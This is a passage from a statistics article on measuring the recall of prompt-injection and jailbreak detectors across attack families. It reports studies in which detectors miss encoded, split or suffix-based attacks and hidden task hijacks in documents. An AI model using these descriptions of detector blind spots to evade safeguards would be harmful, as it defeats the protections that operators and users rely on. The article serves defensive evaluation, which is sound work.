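With $n$ attacks in families of size $m$, each outcome is correlated with the $m-1$ others in its family, so the variance of measured recall becomes

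$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size. For families of eight and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.1, so 40 attacks carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

In the running example, a standard estimate that compares the variance between and within families gives $\rho = 0.14$, a design effect of 2 and an effective sample size of 20. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two misses. Even if all 40 outcomes were independent, both misses would fall in the same family 18% of the time.

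Adding prompts to the same families soon stops helping. With $K$ families, the effective sample size cannot exceed $K/\rho$, which is 16.7 for five families and $\rho = 0.3$, however many prompts the developer writes. Forty attacks from 40 different families would have an effective sample size of 40. For 400 texts, a recall of 90% and $\rho = 0.1$, Anglin gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of 10 and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50.

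### Paraphrases and machine-made variants

A developer can turn 40 attacks into 4,000 in an afternoon by asking a language model to reword them. If the correlation between variants of one attack is 0.9, then 500 variants give only as much information as 1.1 independent attacks. This roughly describes the 500 near-copies that Tehabsim and colleagues evaluated.

Smaller correlations also matter when groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected about 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

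When a test collects several answers to each prompt, it is also easy to confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five answers to each, in which four prompts led to at least one bad answer. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. The 1,640 answers were also not independent, since about half the answers to one of the four prompts were bad.

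Published attack collections have the same problem even when nobody has deliberately added paraphrases. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They found clusters in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. For four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for probing language models, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

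The method finds the clusters automatically, which is useful when nobody recorded which template produced each attack. However, prompts that look alike can get different scores from a detector, and prompts that look different can exploit the same weakness. When a developer knows how the attacks were made, grouping them by technique is normally better.

### Which recall the interval is for

"Recall" can refer to three different quantities once attacks come in families.

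A developer may want to estimate recall on new prompts from these same five families, in equal proportions. The families are then fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from which prompts happened to be written. The Wilson interval of 83.5% to 98.6% is adequate here and if anything slightly too wide. More prompts from the same families will narrow it.

A claim about average recall over all the families attackers might use is more ambitious. The five families are then a sample, so the interval has to account for the chance that another five would have been easier or harder to detect. Only adding more families can narrow this interval much.

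Recall on the next family is even harder to predict than average recall across families. If the detector catches every attack in half of all families and 80% of attacks in the rest, its average recall is 90%. With enough families, the developer could measure that average almost exactly, but recall on the next family would still be either 80% or 100%.

For one set of attacks, Llewellyn and colleagues reported an ordinary interval of 22% to 40% for the attack success rate, but a cluster-based interval of only 24% to 28%. Correcting for dependence normally widens an interval. Theirs was narrower partly because it described the average over the clusters in the test set and left out the variation from drawing other clusters.

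### Clustered standard errors

The simplest correction for average recall replaces the ordinary standard error with a clustered one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for tests of language models that ask several questions about each passage of text. For each family, the developer adds up the differences between the outcomes and overall recall, then squares the total:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in \text{family } j}(y_i - \hat{p})\Bigr)^2$$

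where $y_i$ is 1 if the detector catches attack $i$ and 0 if it misses. If outcomes within families are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all go the same way, each family in effect counts as one observation.

In the running example, each of the four perfect families contributes a total of 0.4 and the weak family contributes −1.6. The standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 3.4 under independence, and the normal interval is 86.2% to 103.8%. It has the usual faults of a normal interval, such as an upper limit above 100%.

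Clustered standard errors also rely on having many families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common rule of thumb that they need about 50 clusters, because they tend to be too small with fewer. With only five families, a developer should at least multiply the variance by 5/4 and replace 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This reduces the lower limit from 86.2% to 81.1%.

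Anglin applies the same idea to the Wilson interval, using an adjusted sample size of

$$n^* = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{K-1}}\right)^2$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is the value from the t distribution for $K$ families. With five families the last factor halves the effective sample size. The table shows what this does to the interval for 38 of 40.

| $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Wilson interval | Wilson interval, also adjusted for having five families |
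|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 83.5% to 98.6% | 76.3% to 99.1% |
| 0.14 | 20 | 76.4% to 99.1% | 65.5% to 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.9 | 70.0% to 99.4% | 56.7% to 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 63.3% to 99.5% | 48.5% to 99.7% |

Anglin tested both adjustments by simulating texts from 5 to 50 people, with an average recall of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. When each person contributed about 30 texts, an interval that ignored the grouping contained the true recall only about 65% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With 20 people, adjusting for the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%. These figures are for the Agresti–Coull interval, but the fully adjusted Wilson interval also had roughly the right coverage.

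### Resampling whole families

The bootstrap can also resample whole families. The developer draws five families at random from the five, with replacement, keeps all eight attacks from each, and calculates recall. *Beyond Detection* (2026) used this method in a test of AI defences against social engineering, with 20 families of scenarios and 10,000 resamples. It warns that the resulting intervals describe variation across the scenarios its researchers constructed and are not guarantees about deployment.

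With five families, you can work out the bootstrap distribution by hand. Each copy of the weak family in a resample lowers recall by five percentage points. The weak family is absent from 33% of resamples, appears once in 41% and appears three or more times in 6%. The percentile interval is therefore 85% to 100%, only slightly wider than the 87.5% to 100% from resampling single attacks.

That small change shouldn't reassure the developer. In the worst family sampled, the detector caught six of the eight attacks, so no resample can have recall below 75%. If the developer had happened to sample only the four easy families, every resample would have had 100% recall.

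A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the attacks within each chosen family, which reduces the interval's lower bound to 82.5%. Anglin found this version more accurate when groups were large. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, its intervals contained the true recall 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for resampling whole people. Both versions included an imaginary extra person with one text classified correctly and one incorrectly, which helps when recall is close to 100%. For groups of about three texts, resampling whole people with the same imaginary person included was accurate enough and gave narrower intervals.

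Economists have developed other bootstrap methods for clustered data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, recommends the wild cluster bootstrap for most regression analyses and finds that bootstrap methods are often more reliable than large-sample formulas. None of these bootstrap methods can measure how much recall varies among attack families missing from the sample.

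### A model of recall by family

A hierarchical model gives each family its own recall and treats those recalls as draws from a common distribution. In the beta-binomial version, family $j$ has recall $p_j$, and the number of its $m$ attacks that the detector catches is $X_j$:

$$p_j \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(dp,\; d(1-p)\bigr), \qquad X_j \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_j)$$

Here $p$ is average recall over all families and $d$ controls how similar recall is across them. The within-family correlation is $\rho = 1/(1+d)$, so a large $d$ means the detector does about equally well on every family.

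Bowyer and colleagues fit this model as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of values for $p$ and $d$ from their prior distributions.
2. Calculate how probable the observed counts, here 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6, would be for each pair.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values of $p$.

Their prior is uniform for $p$ and exponential with a mean of 1 for $d$. The prior for $d$ favors high values of $\rho$, giving a 63% probability that $\rho$ is above 0.5. The next table compares it with an exponential prior with a mean of 10, which lowers that probability to 10%, and with several fixed values of $\rho$. All rows use a uniform prior for $p$.

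| Assumption about families | 95% interval for average recall |
|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 84% to 99% |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 80% to 99% |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 73% to 99% |
| $\rho = 0.5$ | 64% to 98% |
| $\rho$ unknown, $d$ has a prior mean of 10 | about 71% to 99% |
| $\rho$ unknown, $d$ has a prior mean of 1 | about 58% to 98% |

The lower limit depends heavily on the prior because the five families provide little evidence for choosing between these assumptions. Averaged over the uniform prior for $p$, the observed counts are only 1.5 times as probable with $\rho = 0.5$ as with $\rho = 0.1$. A developer who uses this model should report the prior and show the result for at least one other prior. Correlations measured on larger attack collections would be a better basis for the prior than a default setting.

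The model can also estimate recall for each family. With $\rho = 0.3$ and an average recall of 90%, the estimates are about 78% for the weak family and 98% for each of the others, compared with the measured 75% and 100%. Each estimate moves towards the overall average, especially when the family has few attacks, which statisticians call partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes HiBayES, software that applies partial pooling to tests of language models, where questions belong to tasks and tasks belong to broader subjects.

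The prediction for a new family is much less certain. With $\rho = 0.3$, the model gives roughly a 5% chance that the detector will catch fewer than half of the next family's attacks, even though the lower limit for average recall is 73%.

The beta-binomial model is also useful when the detector misses nothing. If it catches all 40 attacks and $\rho$ is 0.3, the one-sided 95% lower limit on average recall is 85.3%, compared with 92.8% under independence. Putting the effective sample size of 12.9 into the formula for independent attacks would give 79.3%. This differs from the beta-binomial limit because the design effect corrects only the variance, while the exact formula depends on the whole distribution. For this reason, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* advises against using an effective sample size in a Clopper–Pearson interval and recommends a beta-binomial interval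 instead.

#### Bowyer and colleagues' test on clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues compared these approaches on simulated tests in which questions came in clusters of varying difficulty, with the same numbers and sizes of datasets as in their experiment with independent questions. In small samples, the normal interval had the wrong coverage with or without clustered standard errors. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals, which ignore the clusters, also failed. Only the Bayesian interval from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size.

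This result shows that accounting for clusters is worthwhile, but the comparison favors the winning method because the simulated values of $p$ and $d$ again came from the model's own priors. If real attack families were more alike than that prior implies, the intervals would be too wide. If they were less alike, or if a detector caught every attack in most families and none in a few, the intervals could be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues also left out non-Bayesian intervals for clustered data because they knew of no ready-made one. Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval, published a year later, would be a natural candidate.

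Every method in this section depends on an estimate of how much recall varies between families, and five families provide only four degrees of freedom for that estimate. Even if family recalls followed a normal distribution and the developer could measure each one exactly, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Real families are harder to handle because recall cannot exceed 100% and many families may be at or near that limit. A few families with very low recall could lower the average considerably, and if one family in five were like this, a sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time.

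### Ranking whole families

The rank argument behind conformal thresholds does not require estimating that variation. If the five families and the next one are exchangeable, the sixth has a 1 in 6 chance of being the hardest for the detector, or slightly less if ties are possible. A million prompts for each of the first five families would be enough to measure their recalls almost perfectly, but would not change this probability.

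A developer needs at least nine families to reduce the chance that a new family is harder than every family in the sample to 10%, and at least 19 to reduce it to 5%. These are the same minimums as for a conformal threshold, but they count families instead of attacks. The stricter guarantee also applies to families. With five families, a developer can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of all families are no harder than the hardest one in the sample. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 families.

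In the running example, the detector caught six of the eight attacks in the hardest family, so even that family's recall is uncertain, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 35% to 97%. The 1 in 6 figure assumes that new families arrive at random, so it is too low if attackers adapt to the detector.

### Conformal thresholds for grouped data

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extended conformal prediction to grouped data, such as repeated measurements on several patients. It treated predictions for an existing group (a patient already in the study) separately from predictions for a new one. The ordinary conformal rule works for an existing group, but it needs at least nine examples from that group for a 90% target. Using data from other groups can make the predictions more precise, but it doesn't reduce that minimum.

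For a new group, they proposed several methods. In terms of attack families, these are:

- **Subsampling once** picks one attack at random from each family and applies the ordinary conformal rule to those. The selected attacks are exchangeable with the first attack from a new family, but the method throws away most of the data.
- **Repeated subsampling** does this many times and averages the results, which makes them less dependent on a lucky or unlucky draw.
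- **Double conformal** calculates a cautious threshold within each family and then a cautious choice among those thresholds. Each step gets half the permitted error.
- **Pooling** averages the families' score distributions, giving each family equal weight, and reads the threshold from the average. It has no correction for small samples, so its guarantee holds only as the number of families becomes large.

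*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adds the correction missing from pooling. The correction assumes what the paper calls hierarchical exchangeability, which means that families are exchangeable with each other and attacks are exchangeable within each family. Attacks in the same family can be as strongly correlated as they like.

Hierarchical conformal prediction gives each of the $K$ families a weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among that family's attacks. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an imaginary attack with the lowest possible score, which stands in for the unseen family. The threshold is the highest attack score with a total weight of at most $\alpha$, the permitted miss rate, below it.

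With five families, the imaginary attack has a weight of 16.7%. This exceeds a permitted miss rate of 10%, so the only way to guarantee 90% recall on the first attack from a new family is to flag every input. The highest guarantee possible without flagging everything is 83.3%, with the threshold at the lowest attack score. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the second-lowest of the 40 scores. Each real attack has a weight of 2.1%, so only one can fall below the threshold before the total weight exceeds 20%. The ordinary conformal rule would use the eighth-lowest score. If the second-lowest attack ties with the 300th-highest benign prompt, as assumed earlier, a detector with this 80% guarantee would flag 15% of harmless prompts.

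Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a coverage target of 80%. They used half the groups to fit a model and the other half for calibration. Coverage in this table corresponds to a detector's recall.

| Method | Coverage with 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage with 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| Pooling | 76.6% | 79.5% |
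| Subsampling once | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 96.3% |

Pooling had coverage below the target when there were few groups, as Dunn and colleagues had also found in simulations with up to about 35 groups. Double conformal was much too conservative. A single subsample gave good average coverage, but its results varied more across datasets. Lee and colleagues also proved that repeated subsampling has the full coverage guarantee, whereas Dunn and colleagues had proved only that it misses at most twice as often as intended.

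These guarantees cover one attack from a new family and hold only on average. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a split conformal method that limits the chance of too high an error rate in a new group. The method finds a threshold for each group and then applies the rank argument to those thresholds. In the running example, a developer could take the second-lowest score in each family and use the lowest of the five as the threshold. With probability at least 5/6, it would catch at least seven of eight attacks from a new family. This threshold is again the second-lowest of the 40 scores, so it has the same drawback as before. A failure probability below 1/6 would need more families.

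A few examples from the new family can help more than hundreds from the old ones. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a group whose first few members are already known. Half of these early examples can help tailor the score to the group, and the rest join the calibration set. To make the new group comparable with the old ones, the method assigns it the size of an old group chosen at random and removes that group from calibration. With five old families of eight attacks each and no early examples, the highest recall a developer could guarantee for the next attack in the new family is 83.3%. Four early examples would raise this to 86.7%, and six would raise it to 92%.

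## Detection of attack families missing from the calibration data

A developer with calibration data from five attack families can calculate the chance that a sixth will be harder to detect than any of them, but not how much harder it will be. Experiments that keep some attack types out of the training or calibration data suggest that the difference can be very large. One detector caught every attack of the types it was trained on, but only 18% of attacks of a type it had not seen.

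Gaps in detecting attack families missing from the calibration data have three main causes. The detector may have learned surface features of familiar attacks, such as a common phrase or format, that the new family lacks. Prompts from the new family may mostly score just below the threshold, so the detector misses nearly all of them even though they score higher than most benign prompts. Or the calibration prompts may differ from real traffic, which gives the threshold the wrong false positive rate and makes recall measured there misleading.

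The false positive rate on fresh traffic shows whether the calibration prompts were representative. To distinguish between the other two causes, a developer can calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for the missed family. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the detector's scores barely separate the family from benign traffic, and moving the threshold won't help much. If the AUROC is high but recall is low, the attacks score above most benign prompts but below the threshold.

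### Detectors that learn surface features

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to tell prompt injections from harmless instructions. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in an input to divert an AI system from its task. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and held out a random tenth of the training pool for testing. The model was 100% accurate on the held-out prompts, but about 70% of them began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

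For a harder test, Akhi kept three types of attack out of training: instructions disguised with an encoding such as base64, instructions split into parts for the model to reassemble, and instructions in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66% from labeling every prompt an attack. The classifier still caught all the attacks of familiar types, but it caught 88.1% of the 180 split ones and only 18.2% of the 300 encoded ones, so unfamiliar types can differ greatly in difficulty. Training on a quarter of the training prompts gave 76.2% accuracy, so more data of the same types made no clear difference.

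Akhi then added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of those two types, combined with the harmless test prompts, rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the classifier now flagged 91% of harmless instructions in encodings it had never seen, up from 8% before the addition. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the classifier had learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of an attack.

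The same shortcut can make a detector appear to generalise well. A published detector from the security company ProtectAI caught all 300 encoded attacks without training on Akhi's data, but it also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts. On 60 injections written by people, the ProtectAI detector caught 37% and Akhi's original classifier caught 22%. A detector trained on other prompts from the same collection caught 98%.

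Akhi used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the encoded attacks. The 24 examples are stronger evidence about surface features, because they changed how the classifier treated both harmful and harmless encoded text.

Public datasets show a similar problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 of them, with about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

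These averages combine very different results for individual datasets. For attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot, recall was 99.5% when other prompts from the same dataset were in the training data and 79.4% when none were. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was left out of training. For attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% and a probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

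One explanation for the gap is that the probes used information about which dataset a prompt came from. A separate probe could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so identifying the dataset was enough to classify every prompt in it. However, the gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC of a related classifier by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it.

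### Benign traffic that differs from the calibration prompts

A detector can also appear to catch more attacks than it does because its threshold flags far more benign traffic than the developer intended. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for four detectors that use a language model's internal computations:

- MTK ranks known benign and malicious prompts by their similarity to the new prompt at each layer of the model, and looks for unusual patterns in the rankings.
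- GradSafe compares the changes that a prompt would make to the model during training with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal activity associated with refusals.
- The last is a linear probe.

They included a simple baseline that scores a prompt by its perplexity, or how improbable its text is to a language model. They tested all five with four open-weight chat models and twelve published families of jailbreaks.

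The researchers first set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. The false positive rates of the probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four chat models, and HiddenDetect's did with three. On WildChat, another collection of prompts from real users, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

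Some of this could be chance, because a threshold set from only 200 prompts can easily have an actual false positive rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that level. Setting MTK's threshold with equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false positives than setting it with Dolly prompts, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, perhaps partly because MTK and the probe also used Dolly prompts as reference examples of harmless text.

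The mismatch inflated recall. MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on the chat model Llama-2 with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with a threshold set from ToxicChat. A developer who reported the 96.5% as recall at a 5% false positive rate would understate the false positive rate by a factor of nearly five.

Leaving benign datasets out of training exposes the same weakness. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. In the running example, the 2,000 benign prompts are ordinary user requests, which is the right source for a chatbot. If the company used the detector to screen emails instead, the same threshold could have a very different false positive rate.

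### Families whose scores cluster near the threshold

Setting the threshold from real users' prompts fixed the false positive rate but revealed very uneven recall. The table gives Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK. The last three columns use the ToxicChat threshold.

| Chat model | False positive rate, Dolly threshold | False positive rate, ToxicChat threshold | Average recall | Lowest recall for a family | Highest recall for a family |
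|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% (Zulu) | 96.3% (IJP) |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.2% (SAA) | 95.6% (AutoDAN) |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 10.8% (AutoDAN) | 100% (SAA) |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% (SAA) | 92.2% (nanoGCG) |

SAA attacks end with a string of characters chosen to break a model's safeguards, and AutoDAN attacks use automatically evolved templates. Each was the easiest family to detect on one chat model and the hardest on another, so difficulty depends on the detector and the model as well as the attack.

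A detector can separate an attack family well from benign inputs overall and still miss most of its attacks at a given threshold. For SAA attacks on Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.942, but recall was only 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4%. If the attack and benign scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of about 73% at the same false positive rate.

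The explanation is that a family made from one template can get nearly identical scores. Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score and a share $q$ of benign prompts score higher. Then, for a false positive rate of $\alpha$,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-q, \qquad \text{recall} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha < q \\ 1 & \text{if } \alpha > q\end{cases}$$

For an AUROC of 0.942, $q$ is 5.8%. The real SAA prompts, whose recall jumped to 100% once the false positive rate reached 7.6%, come close to this extreme case. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt at the 5% threshold but only 0.2% of them at the 1% threshold. In the running example, if every attack in a sixth family scored just below the 30th-highest benign score, the detector would miss them all despite an AUROC of 0.985.

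The published SAA prompts are near-copies of a single request. To check that this request wasn't responsible for the low recall, the researchers combined the SAA template and its suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, recall rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffix had lowered the scores on those models. On Vicuna, recall rose only to 6.7%.

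The problem was not limited to MTK or to one family. At a 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for it. At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. (GradSafe and HiddenDetect needed adapting for some models, so these results are not a fair ranking of the detectors.)

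Other misses occurred because the detector's score ranked attacks poorly against benign prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA was 0.09, meaning that the attacks usually scored lower than benign prompts. A developer could fix that only by using a different score. The perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt at the 1% target on three of the four models, because the added characters look like gibberish. Its detection rate averaged no more than 17% across the twelve families, so it would be a poor detector on its own, though useful alongside another.

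### Adding examples of a missed family

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether giving a detector examples of an attack family it misses helps it detect that family. They used MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test, and reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each figure below is an average over three reference banks.

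| Chat model | SAA recall: original bank | SAA recall: control | SAA recall: SAA-like examples | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

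Adding SAA-like examples greatly raised SAA recall on three of the models. Average recall on the other eleven families fell by six or seven points on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but on Llama-2 it fell no further than in the control. On Mistral, adding the examples reduced recall on SAA and nearly eliminated it on the other families. A developer who adds examples of one family therefore has to retest all the others.

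Randomly redrawing the bank's reference prompts, with everything else unchanged, made SAA recall on Mistral range from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed that MTK's developers configured, while the median over 50 seeds, including that one, was 30.3%. Average AUROC varied relatively little across draws, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the instability.

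Akhi's 24 examples had a side effect on harmless prompts rather than on other attacks. A developer can catch both problems more easily by collecting harmless prompts in the same format as the new attacks, for both training and testing, and measuring recall for each attack family at an unchanged false positive rate.

### Frozen thresholds on unfamiliar attacks

A company may buy a detector, set its threshold once and then face several kinds of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) simulated this with ProtectAI's detector, two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model prompted to judge whether an input contained an injection. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections and harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. The next table gives each detector's recall on the direct injections and on three other kinds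 of attack, with the share of harmless documents it flagged in the last column.

| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams and misinformation in documents | Task hijacks in documents | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 45.2% | 86.4% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard 2, 86M | 46.8% | 99.0% | 78.3% | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard 2, 22M | 16.3% | 91.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
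| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 68.8% | 91.9% | 53.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |

The attacks in the two document columns hide an instruction in an email or table, either to insert harmful content or to change what the model does, for example by making it answer in code. Recall on the collection used to set the threshold predicted recall on other collections poorly, and could overestimate or underestimate it. All four detectors did badly on task hijacks. They did better on jailbreaks, which Biswas attributes to the released detectors having been built for such attacks.

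The detectors failed on hijacks for different reasons. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 and flagged harmless documents more often than documents containing a hijack, so no threshold could have made it useful. The larger Prompt-Guard caught 78.3% of the harmful insertions but only 30.7% of the hijacks, whose wording is harmless, so it may respond more to dangerous content than to hidden instructions.

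The Qwen judge usually scored hijacks higher than harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, yet it missed 80.5% of the hijacks. Its threshold was too strict for documents, flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of the intended 1%. A threshold set to flag 1% of harmless documents would have been lower, but AUROC alone doesn't determine how many more hijacks it would have caught. That depends on where the scores cluster, as the SAA attacks show.

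Biswas built only 60 harmful insertions and 150 hijacks, by adding instructions from a few categories to existing documents. Even so, the gap between jailbreaks and hijacks is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues tested a conformal threshold in a similar way. They calibrated Conf-Guard, their detector for whole conversations, on attacks from 10 of their 13 jailbreak strategies and tested it on the other three (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door). The detector blocked the guaranteed share of attacks with most of the underlying classifiers. One of the exceptions was the larger Prompt-Guard 2, which Biswas tested.

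The researchers concluded that Conf-Guard can be quite robust to unfamiliar strategies. But their test was fairly mild, because the same language model wrote the attacks for all 13 strategies, on the same ten topics. They also report results for only one of the 286 possible ways to leave out three strategies. The failures are more informative than the successes because they occurred even under these favourable conditions. Reweighting the calibration attacks, a common correction for changed inputs, can't fix a threshold when the calibration set contains nothing like the new family.

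### Near-perfect recall on held-out families

Detectors don't always do worse on new attack families. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gave it. They trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. Recall was 99.9% on one family and 100% on the other three, with no false positives.

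The way AdvGuard represents attacks helps explain this. It converts each query in a session to an embedding and links the query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. The links form a graph, and the final classifier receives only their strength and how they connect, not the text of the queries.

The four families were made in very different ways, including paraphrasing, random mutation and automated search, but all of them involved sending many reworded versions of the same request. Benign queries were mostly unrelated to one another. The classifier used only features that captured this repetition, so a new family looked much like the old ones. Leaving a family out of the training data removed its wording, which the classifier didn't use, but left plenty of examples of repetition.

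The result is encouraging for developers who can find a feature that attacks cannot work without. It would not apply to an attack family that succeeds with a single query, because the graph analysis requires a query history. Nayan and colleagues set the minimum at 30 related queries and use a separate text classifier until then. They acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection.

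The absence of false positives also depends on the benign data. In other tests, AdvGuard flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries when these came from real conversations, where people naturally ask related questions. Four families are also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all the families attackers might use, catching all four would give 95% confidence only that the detector catches at least 47% of families equally well.

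### Leave-one-family-out testing

A developer can run a similar test on a threshold, even with 40 attacks:

1. Group the attacks by technique, and merge groups that share a template.
2. Remove one family from everything it has influenced, including the detector's training data, its reference examples and the calibration set.
3. Set the threshold with the same rule as before, using the remaining families.
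4. Measure recall on the removed family and the false positive rate on benign prompts that did not help set the threshold.
5. Repeat for every family, and report each result separately.

If the threshold is set using only benign prompts and the detector never trained on any of the attack families, step 3 changes nothing. The developer in the running example meets both conditions, so the recalls of 100% for four families and 75% for the fifth are already results for held-out families.

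The test is more informative when attack scores determine the threshold. Suppose the developer wants 95% recall on average and uses the conformal rule. With one family removed, 32 attacks remain, and the threshold is the lowest of their scores. As in earlier sections, suppose the two missed attacks tie with the 600th- and 300th-highest benign prompts. The next-lowest attacks belong to other families and score between the 15th- and 16th-highest benign prompts. For simplicity, the false positive rates below come from the same 2,000 benign prompts, since those prompts don't affect this threshold.

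| Family left out | Attacks caught in that family | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The weak family | 6 of 8 | 0.75% |
| Each of the other four | 8 of 8 | 30% |

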